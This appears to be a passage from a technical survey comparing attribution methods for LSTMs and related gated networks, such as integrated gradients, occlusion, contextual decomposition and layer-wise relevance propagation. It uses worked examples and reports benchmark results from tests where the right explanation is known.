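Gradient times input gives the gate almost no credit because the gate is saturated, with a slope of only 0.018. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a basic defect of gradients. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise. Similarly, a token that pushes a gate firmly open or shut gets little credit for doing so. Where nothing is saturated, the method gives too much credit instead. For a product $a \times b$, each factor gets $ab$, so the total is twice the output.

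The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In an LSTM, all the embeddings change together along the line from the baseline to the input, and the network recomputes every gate at each point. A gate that is saturated at the input therefore still contributes through the part of the line where its value was changing. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

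But the division depends on the path. If $u$ rises to 4 first while $v$ stays at 0, the product stays at 0 until $v$ moves, so the candidate gets all 0.748. If $v$ rises first, the gate is still at 0.5, so the candidate gets 0.381 and the gate gets 0.367. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives an example with a path that doubles back, taking the product $x_1 x_2$ from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). The product is 0 at both ends, but $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1.

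Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. They concede that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, satisfies the same axioms but gives different scores. If a function returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proofs singling out integrated gradients each fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

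Integrated gradients also requires a choice of baseline, and text has no obvious neutral input. Murdoch and colleagues experimented at length and consulted the method's creators before choosing a sequence of full stops for their LSTMs. They also rescaled the scores for each review.

Occlusion recomputes all later gates, so it measures a token's whole effect, through both content and gates. It is the leave-one-out method of the two-token example, with removal defined so that the token's time step still runs and its gates are computed from the previous hidden state and the biases. Each factor of a product is credited with the full drop in output that removing it causes, which is why the total in the table exceeds the output. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares how much computation the methods need. Gradient times input scores all $T$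 tokens with one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate forward pass for each token, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

### Cell decomposition

Murdoch and Szlam built their word scores from the LSTM's own equations. A class score is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state, $o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$, with some weight vector $w$. Since the cell state starts at zero, $\tanh(c_T)$ equals the sum of its changes from step to step. That gives each word a score:

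$$s_j = w \cdot \big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})]\big)$$

The word scores add up exactly to the class score. Murdoch and Szlam take the exponential of each word's score to get the factor by which that word multiplies the unnormalised probability of the class.

They found that these scores flagged many unimportant words, because a word keeps its credit even if later forget gates erase what it wrote. Their refined version replaces the cell states with partial sums of the terms of the unrolled sum. With $e_k$ for the content that step $k$ wrote and later forget gates left in place:

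$$s'_j = w \cdot \Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{j} e_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{j-1} e_k\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

Both versions use the values that $f$, $i$ and $o$ had during the run, without accounting for which tokens produced those values. They differ in how they treat forgetting. Suppose again that one token writes 0.8 to memory and the next only erases, leaving 0.08. With $w$ and the final output gate at 1, the original version assigns 0.664 to the first token and −0.584 to the second. The refined version assigns 0.080 and 0. The refinement removes false credit from words whose content has been erased, but it also removes the only sign of which token erased it.

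The scores also depend on the order in which the terms are added. In the two-token example, the first token's term was 0.720 and the second's was 0.097. Adding them in reading order gives scores of 0.617 and 0.056, while the reverse order would give the same tokens 0.577 and 0.096. The scores differ because tanh flattens as its input grows, so each term here adds less when it comes second.

### Contextual decomposition

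Contextual decomposition also reuses the LSTM's equations, but it opens up the gates. The user picks a phrase, which may be a single word, and Murdoch and colleagues split both states at every step into a phrase part $\beta$ and a rest $\gamma$:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The phrase part is meant to hold what comes solely from the phrase, and the rest holds everything that involves other tokens, including their interactions with the phrase. At the end of the sequence, $w \cdot \beta_T$ is the phrase's score.

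To carry the split through a gate, the method first has to write the gate as a sum. The input to a forget gate has four parts, from the current token, the phrase part of the hidden state, the rest of the hidden state, and the bias. The sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids, so Murdoch and colleagues divide the gate's value among the parts as Shapley values do, by averaging over the orders in which the parts can be added. For tanh with two parts, the share of $y_1$ is

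$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

They call this step linearisation. For the two terms above, 0.720 and 0.097, it gives 0.597 and 0.076, each the average of that term's results under the two orders. Doing this for one activation function at one step takes far less computation than computing Shapley values for the whole network. When one of the parts is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues got better results by always adding it first. For a sigmoid, the bias then gets all of $\sigma(b)$, including the 0.5 that the gate would have with no input.

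With the gate written as a sum, the product with the old cell state expands into eight terms:

$$f_t \odot c_{t-1} = \big[L(W_f x_t) + L(V_f \beta_{t-1}) + L(V_f \gamma_{t-1}) + L(b_f)\big] \odot \big[\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1}\big]$$

The method assigns each term to the phrase or to the rest of the input, depending on whether the current token is inside the phrase.

| Part of the forget gate | Times old phrase content $\beta^c_{t-1}$ | Times other old content $\gamma^c_{t-1}$ |
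|---|---|---|
| Current token, $L(W_f x_t)$ | phrase | rest |
| Phrase part of hidden state, $L(V_f \beta_{t-1})$ | phrase | rest |
| Rest of hidden state, $L(V_f \gamma_{t-1})$ | rest | rest |
| Bias, $L(b_f)$ | phrase | rest |

If the current token is outside the phrase, its term moves to the rest as well. The phrase then keeps only

$$\beta^f_t = \big[L(V_f \beta_{t-1}) + L(b_f)\big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$

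This has a large effect over long spans. Suppose a forget gate stays at 0.95 for ten steps after the phrase, with 0.73 of that 0.95 coming from a bias of 1 and the rest from the later tokens. The memory still holds 60 per cent of what the phrase wrote, but the method attributes only about 4 per cent to the phrase alone. It classes the other 56 per cent as joint effects, since the later tokens helped to preserve it.

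The input gate times the candidate expands in the same way into sixteen terms, because each factor has four parts. For a token inside the phrase, eight of these terms count toward the phrase. They are all the combinations of the token, the phrase part of the hidden state and the two biases, except bias times bias. For a token outside the phrase, only three terms count toward the phrase. The new phrase part of the cell state is the sum of the phrase terms from both products.

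The method leaves the output gate undivided. It splits $\tanh(c_t)$ by linearisation and multiplies both parts by the full $o_t$:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t) \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L(\gamma^c_t)$$

Murdoch and colleagues could have expanded this product too, but found that doing so didn't improve the results. Because they left it unexpanded, a phrase's score still contains gate values that other tokens helped to set. If a later word shuts the output gate, the scores of all earlier phrases shrink, and no term in the decomposition attributes that reduction to the later word.

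The method measures an interaction by scoring a whole phrase such as "not good" and subtracting the scores of "not" and "good". Which terms count towards the phrase is a convention, and Jumelet and colleagues later changed it. Each phrase needs its own forward pass, so scoring every word in a sentence takes about as much computation as occlusion.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the class score as the relevance of the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each operation among that operation's inputs. Its central principle is conservation, meaning that each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the scores of the network's inputs add up to the class score. In practice, biases and a small stabilising constant absorb some of the relevance.

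Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended the method to LSTMs. For a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The stabilising constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a candidate has relevance 0.6 and its input sum of 3.0 consists of 0.5 from the token, 2.2 from the hidden state and 0.3 from the bias, the token receives relevance 0.10, the hidden state 0.44 and the bias 0.06. An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance through unchanged.

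The factors of a product don't each contribute a share of the total, as the terms of a sum do, so products need a separate rule for dividing relevance. Arras and colleagues proposed giving none of the relevance to the gate and all of it to the other factor, the signal. Depending on the product, the signal is the candidate, the old cell state or the cell state after tanh. They argued that the gate's effect is already included through the forward pass, because a nearly shut gate makes the product small, so little relevance reaches the product from above.

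Arras and colleagues compare this rule with three others. They trace the proportional rule to work on machine translation and to *RUDDER* (2018), a method for redistributing delayed rewards in reinforcement learning. The equal split also comes from *RUDDER*. The table shows how all four rules divide a relevance of −0.3, the product of a gate of 0.6 and a candidate of −0.5.

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Gate | Candidate |
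|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | $0$ | $1$ | 0 | −0.30 |
| Proportional | $z_g/(z_g+z_s)$ | $z_s/(z_g+z_s)$ | −1.80 | 1.50 |
| Absolute values | $\lvert z_g\rvert/(\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert)$ | $\lvert z_s\rvert/(\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert)$ | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Half each | $0.5$ | $0.5$ | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The proportional rule divides by the sum of the gate and the signal, although the network multiplies them. When the two nearly cancel, the shares become very large, and here a candidate that lowered the memory receives positive credit. Taking absolute values keeps the shares between 0 and 1, but when the gate is almost fully open at 0.99 and the candidate is 0.3, the gate receives most of the credit even though it reduced the candidate by only 1 per cent.

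Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give a mathematical argument for the signal-takes-all rule. They model the product's relevance as a function of the two inputs to the activation functions:

$$R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \cdot k$$

where $k$ is a constant. They then expand this function around the nearest point where it is zero, and read the shares off the linear terms. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the function can only vanish where $z_s = 0$, and the nearest such point leaves the gate unchanged. The gate's linear term is therefore

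$$\sigma'(z_g) \cdot \tanh(0) \cdot k \cdot (z_g - z_g) = 0$$

and the signal's term is $\sigma(z_g) \cdot k \cdot z_s$. The match is exact if the signal uses no squeezing function. With tanh, the signal's term overshoots when the candidate is saturated.

The argument for giving the gate no credit depends on comparing the product of gate and candidate with zero. A candidate can easily reach zero, but a gate only approaches it as its input goes to negative infinity. A comparison with a fully open gate, to measure how much content a token kept out, would give the gate a nonzero share.

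### What giving the gate nothing implies

Under the signal-takes-all rule, the output gate gets no relevance, so the final hidden state's relevance all passes to the final cell state. It then splits between the old content and the newly written content in proportion to their sizes. The old content's share goes to the previous cell state, and the new content's share goes to the candidate. Because the candidate's input is a weighted sum, the candidate's relevance is divided among the current token, the previous hidden state and the bias.

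Relevance therefore flows back to the previous hidden state only through $V_g$, the candidate's recurrent weights. None passes through the recurrent or input weights of the three gates, so a token that acts only through a gate scores exactly zero. For example, if "hardly" added nothing to memory but closed the input gate to "funny", it would score zero even if deleting it would turn a negative classification into a positive one. Its effect would appear only as a small score for "funny".

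The justification that gates have already scaled the signal accounts for how much relevance gets through, but not for which words set the gates. In trained networks, those words may lose less credit than this suggests, because they usually also add content to the memory. Arras and colleagues (2017) found that negating words in film reviews did receive relevance, and that its sign depended on the words that followed. Under their rule, a negating word can receive relevance only if it also reached the memory through a candidate, either its own or a later one.

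In a 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues analyse how relevance spreads over time and derive a simple formula in which the content written at each step receives relevance equal to its term in the unrolled sum, multiplied by a constant. They note that the product of forget gates tends to shrink exponentially, so only recent steps get much relevance unless the gates are at 1. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the candidate reads only the current input, whereas in an ordinary LSTM it also reads the previous hidden state. Relevance that reaches a candidate can therefore travel back to earlier tokens, which the full procedure accounts for but the formula does not.

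A separate objection comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. They require that two networks which compute the same function for every input should get the same attributions, and LRP doesn't guarantee this. An LSTM provides a case of its own. Since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$, the new content can also be written as

$$i_t \odot \tanh(z_t) = 2\, i_t \odot \sigma(2 z_t) - i_t$$

The two sides are equal for every input. On the left, the input gate is treated as a gate and receives no credit. On the right, it also appears alone as a term in a sum, so the rule for sums gives it a share. The remaining product on the right has two sigmoids, and neither is obviously the signal. A token's score can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the equation. The argument for treating gates and candidates differently is that the LSTM's designers gave them different roles, and an explanation of the mechanism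 should respect those roles.

### The two-token example again

In the two-token example, the first token left 0.720 in memory and lowered the input gate to 0.121, so the second token wrote 0.097 instead of 0.705. The interaction was the difference between these two values, −0.608.

LRP with the signal-takes-all rule splits the starting relevance of 0.817 into 0.720 for the old content and 0.097 for the new, and assigns none to the gates. The candidate in this example doesn't depend on the hidden state, so the 0.097 goes to the second token. The result is the same as in the unrolled sum, and the second token's score includes the whole interaction.

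This changes if the candidate does depend on the hidden state. Suppose its value of 0.8 came from an input of 1.1, with 0.7 from the second token and 0.4 from the hidden state. Then 0.035 of the 0.097 would be credited to the first token, which would score 0.755, and the second token would score 0.062. The scores would still not reflect the suppression of the input gate.

Contextual decomposition needs one more detail, namely what the second token and the bias each contribute to the gates. Let the bias alone supply the 2 inside the input gate, and let it also set the forget gate. Linearising the input gate then gives the bias $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and the hidden state $0.121 - 0.881 = -0.760$. The expansion is

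$$i_2 g_2 = (0.881 - 0.760) \times 0.8 = 0.705 - 0.608$$

When the phrase is the second token, the 0.705 belongs to the phrase because it combines the token with a bias. The −0.608 goes to the rest because it combines the token with the hidden state that the first token produced. When the phrase is the first token, its score is 0.720, and the −0.608 again goes to the rest. When the phrase is both tokens, the score is 0.817. The method therefore leaves the interaction out of each token's own score, but subtracting those two scores from 0.817 recovers all of it.

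Whether the scores match what each token would do alone depends on the bias. If the second token supplied the 2 instead, the average over orders would include an order in which the hidden state had already lowered the gate. The second token's score would be 0.593 instead of 0.705, and the measured interaction would be −0.497. That score would then include part of the first token's influence, although it is supposed to reflect the second token alone.

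Giving the gates half of the relevance produces an odd result for the first token. In the version where the bias supplies the 2, the input gate receives a relevance of 0.048. Its input sum is $2 - 3.98 = -1.98$, and the rule for sums divides the relevance in proportion to the terms. The hidden state gets $-3.98 / -1.98 = 2.01$ times 0.048, or 0.097, so the first token receives extra positive credit for an action that lowered the final memory.

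| Method | First token | Second token | Neither token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.720 | 0.097 | 0 |
| LRP, half each | 0.457 | 0.048 | 0.311 (biases) |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.720 | 0.705 | −0.608 (interaction) |

### Newer rules for gated products

Later work on other architectures has reopened the question of how much credit a gate should get. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts relevance propagation to Mamba, a recurrent model for long sequences. At each step, Mamba computes $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current input and play roles similar to those of the forget and input gates. Plain gradient times input breaks conservation here, and *MambaLRP* derives the surplus, which is the inputs' influence through $A_t$, $B_t$ and a similar output parameter. The method restores conservation by treating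 these parameters as constants, so the explanation leaves out the effect that a token has by setting the gates.

Mamba also multiplies the output of this recurrence by a second branch computed from the same input. MambaLRP gives each branch half of the product's relevance, which cancels the doubling that gradient times input produces. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than treating one branch as a constant. The second branch is called a gate, but it uses the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, which is zero at zero and has no upper limit, so unlike an LSTM gate it can supply content as well as scale it. If both branches are treated as locally linear, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would also split the relevance equally.

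Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, compute a similar product when they multiply attention weights, which set how much each position contributes, by value vectors, which hold the content. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two ways of assigning relevance to this product. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance flows through them. AttnLRP divides the relevance between both factors, and the justification is the same Taylor framework that Arras and colleagues used to give the gate none. The framework evidently permits either answer, depending on where one expands the function and how one distributes the remainder.

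*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP gives each factor in a product half of the relevance, then propagates the attention weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. This step doesn't conserve relevance, because a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, and that output acts like a bias. An LSTM gate has the same property, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Applying the half rule to LSTM gates would therefore require deciding how to treat this 0.5. LRP usually ignores it by passing relevance unchanged through activations.

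The 2017 rule is still used for gated recurrent networks. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) calls it widely adopted and applies it to GRUs that store the history of each node in a changing network. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) gives every link inside an LSTM cell a coefficient, which is 1 for signals and weighted sums and 0 for gates. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) also covers sums and products in one formula, with signal-takes-all as its example for products. A gate's coefficient could take other values in such a formula, but conservation alone doesn't determine which one is right.

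## Tests in which the right explanation is known

An explanation method can give tokens scores that add up to the network's output and still credit the wrong tokens. To find out which methods do this, researchers have built tasks in which they know the right scores, or at least the right tokens, in advance.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In their 2019 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues used LSTMs with a single memory entry that read a sequence of number pairs. Two pairs, at random positions, each contain a number the network must use, followed by a zero. The other pairs each contain a zero followed by a random distractor. The two numbers to use are $n_a$ and $n_b$, in order of arrival. Some networks learned to output $n_a + n_b$ and others $n_a - n_b$. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks on sequences of 4 to 10 pairs and tested them on 2,500 sequences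 of 13 or 14 pairs, where the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001.

The first number should score $n_a$, the second $n_b$ in addition or $-n_b$ in subtraction, and the distractors zero. The table shows the correlation, in per cent, between each of the two numbers and the score each method gave it. A perfect method would get 100 and 100 on addition, and 100 and −100 on subtraction. The last column gives the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on the two numbers in the subtraction task.

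| Method | Addition, $n_a$ | Addition, $n_b$ | Subtraction, $n_a$ | Subtraction, $n_b$ | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half each | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
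| LRP, absolute values | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Unlike addition, subtraction needs the coupling. To add, the network can write each number to memory in the same way, whatever came before. Suppose it used gates and a candidate that depended only on the current token to subtract, and that the distractors left the memory unchanged. For two equal numbers, it would write the same amount $v$ each time, and the memory would end at $fv + v = (1+f)v$, where $f$ is the forget gate at the second number. The right answer is 0, but since $f$ is never negative, the memory could end at 0 only if $v$ were 0, and then the network would store nothing. To subtract, the network has to use the hidden state, which indicates that one number has already arrived.

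Contextual decomposition scored perfectly on addition, but its correlations on subtraction were −26 and −50 per cent. These results also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 points. Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates make its linearisation inaccurate. The definition of the score may also contribute. Contextual decomposition leaves out a token's joint effects with other tokens, but the second number counts negatively only because the first came before it, so its effect alone needn't be $-n_b$.

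Arras and colleagues attribute occlusion's poor results to inputs unlike the training data. Every training input contained two relevant numbers, and occlusion removes one. It replaces the removed pair with two zeros, which is also unfamiliar because every training pair contained a number with an absolute value of at least 0.5. This could explain why occlusion assigned three quarters of the relevance in the subtraction task to distractors.

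The three LRP rules that assign some relevance to gates failed even on the addition task. They pass a gate's relevance back to the tokens that determined its value, including distractors at which the forget gate stayed open.

The test favors the two methods that passed. A network that has learned $n_a - n_b$ accurately should have slopes near 1 and −1, so gradient times input gets close to the right scores however the network computes its answer. The standard also gives the first number no credit for turning the second one negative, so a method that ignores a token's effect on the gates isn't penalized. Arras and colleagues describe passing the task as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

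### Networks with weights set by hand

A trained network may solve a task in an unexpected way, so a strange attribution score could be correct. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this doubt by choosing the weights of four LSTMs by hand. All four solve their tasks perfectly. Hao applied five methods to them: occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP with the signal-takes-all rule, and saliency, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to a token's vector, summed over the vector's entries.

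One network computes whether a string contains more a's than b's, using its single memory entry as a counter. The gates always stay open, and the candidate adds 0.46 for an a and subtracts 0.46 for a b regardless of the hidden state, so there is no coupling between the previous hidden state and the current token. The two letters should therefore get scores of about equal size and opposite sign. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave such scores. Saliency gave every token zero because the slopes for the two letters cancel.

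LRP gave a score of zero to every letter in any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. Such a stretch returns the counter almost exactly to 0, and LRP then divides by the counter's value plus a stabilising constant of 0.001. If the counter's value is a small number $\delta$, the letters keep only about $\delta/(\delta + 0.001)$ of their proper scores. Hao confirmed this cause by opening the gates slightly less, so that the counter ended further from 0. The share of test strings with zeroed stretches fell from 99.8 to 0.2 per cent, but the network's accuracy was only 90.1 per cent at the setting that gave 0.2 per cent.

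Two other networks perform the same task and classify every string identically, but they compute the answer differently. They check whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains an a followed later by a b, a b by a c, a c by a d, or a d by a c. The first network keeps seven counters in its cell state. Four count the letters, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. The second simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Its forget gate erases the cell state at every step, so an early letter can affect the answer only through the hidden state.

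Hao removed the highest-scoring letter from a string, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair was left. The table gives the percentage of letters removed, averaged over 100 random strings. A lower percentage is better. Random removal eliminated 96.1 per cent of the letters, and the best possible result was 42.7 per cent.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
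| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |

On the automaton network, every method except occlusion did about as well as chance. For the class the network chose, LRP, saliency and gradient times input gave a nonzero score only to the last letter, and integrated gradients gave scores with no obvious pattern. Occlusion did better because replacing a letter with zeros has the side effect of setting the hidden state to zero, which restarts the automaton. A letter therefore gets a nonzero score exactly when the network would classify the part of the string after it differently from the whole string.

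The automaton's units are saturated, meaning almost fully on or off, so the gradients through them are close to zero. Gradients might carry more of the signal in a trained network with less saturated gates. Saturation doesn't explain LRP's failure as easily, because LRP passes relevance through an activation unchanged, whatever its slope.

In the counter network, LRP also missed the a in "acb". This a doesn't raise any of the three pair counters itself and only makes the later b count, but without it the string would lose its only pair. LRP gave it zero, which is the score the signal-takes-all rule gives a token that acts only through a gate. Occlusion got this string right but failed on "aacb", where it gave both a's zero because either one is enough to make the b count.

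The fourth network reads strings of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It keeps the unclosed brackets in a stack, and when one closes, the bracket beneath it returns to the top through the candidate's recurrent weights. LRP identified the matching bracket, though it also gave smaller scores to other unclosed ones. The candidate was so saturated that gradient times input, saliency and even integrated gradients gave zero everywhere. LRP can evidently trace the previous hidden state's influence when it passes through the candidate.

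Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks computing the same function get the same scores. Hao built versions of the pair-counting network that differed by less than 0.001 in how much each letter added to a counter, yet integrated gradients gave them visibly different scores. The requirement still holds, because the functions aren't exactly equal, but it offers little protection in practice.

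### Evidence early in a long sequence

The arithmetic task had at most 14 steps. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) found that in sequences of 100 steps, the saliency of early steps, measured as the absolute slope of the class score, fades.

They derive this from the product of one-step derivatives between step $t$ and the end. If the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights is below 1, they argue, the terms containing those weights die out, and each step contributes only

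$$o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

This overstates the fading, because the output gate and the slope of tanh enter the direct route only once, at the end. But the forget gates alone can still cause fading. If they are all 0.95, the slope along the direct route falls to 21 per cent after 30 steps and 0.6 per cent after 100. The same would happen in a model whose gates read only the current token, so the coupling doesn't cause this part of the problem.

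To test saliency scores, Ismail and colleagues generated random noise with 100 features per time step. During a known interval, they added 1 to some features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They measured the overlap between the saliency scores and the data on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Position of the signal | LSTM accuracy (per cent) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4 | 0.000 |
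| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6 | 0.000 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100.0 | 0.019 |

The first row is weak evidence against saliency. The LSTM was barely better than chance, so it hadn't learned to use the early signal, and a score of zero for those steps may be correct. The second row is much more damaging. The network classified 98.6 per cent of the sequences correctly, which it could only do by using the steps in the middle, and saliency still showed nothing there. (The overlap scores are low in general. An LSTM that Ismail and colleagues modified to keep early slopes alive reached 0.124 on the same data.)

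Saturation may be part of the reason, since slightly changing a signal that the network has stored firmly may barely change the output.

Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in LSTMs trained on brain scans to recognise which task a person was performing. Each recording covered the task and then a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it held no useful information. Yet over 70 per cent of the top tenth of features by saliency came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the features picked out by saliency in the modified network lowered the same ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, so it had relied on features that its own saliency scores ranked too low.

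They chose saliency to represent more complex gradient methods, but the results don't show how far those methods share the problem. Integrated gradients in particular can credit a token whose slope is zero at the actual input.

### Finding the right words in real text

Nobody knows the right score for every word in ordinary text, but we can know roughly where the evidence is. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from different documents and joined them in groups of ten. If a network assigns such a hybrid to the topic "electronics", the most relevant word should come from an electronics post. An explanation method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest comes from a post on the assigned topic.

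Their other test uses subject-verb agreement. In "the children with the telescope", the next verb has to be plural because of "children", not "telescope". An LSTM can predict with over 99 per cent accuracy whether the verb is singular or plural from the preceding words. When its prediction is right, the explanation method should rank the subject as the most relevant word.

Poerner and colleagues also tested quasi-recurrent networks, which compute their gates from a window of neighbouring inputs instead of the hidden state. This gives a rough check on how the coupling affects each method. The table shows the percentage of hits when the documents are newsgroup posts. The substring model, Poerner and colleagues' own method, runs the network on 3,000 random extracts of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs.

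| Method | Posts, LSTM | Posts, quasi-LSTM | Verbs, LSTM | Verbs, quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 59 | 72 | 73 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 60 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
| Occlusion | 60 | 77 | 86 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 77 | 80 | 86 | 90 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 79 | 85 | 86 | 91 |
| Substring model | 83 | 86 | 67 | 63 |
| Random word | 22 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

The study's results only partly support the view that the coupling makes attribution harder. Without the coupling, every method did better on newsgroup posts, and most did at least as well on verbs. But on Yelp reviews, LRP scored 91 per cent for the LSTM and 84 for the quasi-LSTM. For GRUs, whose gates also depend on the hidden state, LRP found the right part of the newsgroup posts 82 per cent of the time, against 83 for quasi-GRUs, and gradient times input got 79 against 76. The networks also differ in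 more than their gates' inputs. A window spreads information between neighbouring words, and the hybrid test doesn't penalise a method for picking the wrong word within the right sentence.

Gradient times input did much worse on newsgroup posts for the LSTM than for the GRU. Poerner and colleagues had attributed this to saturation, since an LSTM's cell state can grow large while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1. But integrated gradients, which should correct for saturation, improved the LSTM's result by only one point. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the 50 points they used to approximate the integral may have been too few.

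Poerner and colleagues advise against cell decomposition because it follows only the direct route, yet it came within two points of LRP on both LSTM tests. For these tasks, the direct route seems to have held enough information to find the right word. But the tests require a method to find only the top word, so it could pass while missing every word that acted through a gate.

The substring model was best on newsgroup posts but much weaker on the verb test, where choosing the last word before the verb would have scored 66 per cent. Its six-word extracts can't show a dependency that spans ten words. The verb test is also imperfect, because in "few if any events in history" the word "few" is a fair clue to a plural verb but isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the percentages.

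### Sentiment and context

The evaluations that favour contextual decomposition come from sentiment analysis. Murdoch and colleagues compared its word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. They also took film reviews in which a phrase one third to two thirds as long as the review had the opposite sentiment to the whole, according to human labels. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

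| Method | Correlation, film reviews | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Arras and colleagues object that the linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. This seems right to us. If an LSTM's word scores matched the linear model's fixed weights perfectly, either the LSTM would be ignoring context or the scores would fail to show its use of context. The correlation is a reasonable check that a method scores "excellent" as positive, but it can't measure how well the method handles the coupling.

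Arras and colleagues extend the objection to phrase labels, because annotators judged each phrase apart from its sentence. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scores "favorite" as strongly positive, while the other methods score it as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the score should measure the word's own sentiment. But "favorite" may have helped make this sentence negative, in which case a negative score would correctly describe its effect in context. Contextual decomposition is meant to measure what a phrase contributes alone, which is close to what the annotators judged, so the test suits it better than it suits leave-one-out.

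Negation gives a fairer test of interactions. Murdoch and colleagues collected phrases like "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting" and measured the interaction in each, which should be positive for the first and negative for the second. Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two groups, while the leave-one-out scores overlapped around zero. The first method thus recovered the direction of an interaction in a trained LSTM, which none of the tests based on single-word scores requires.

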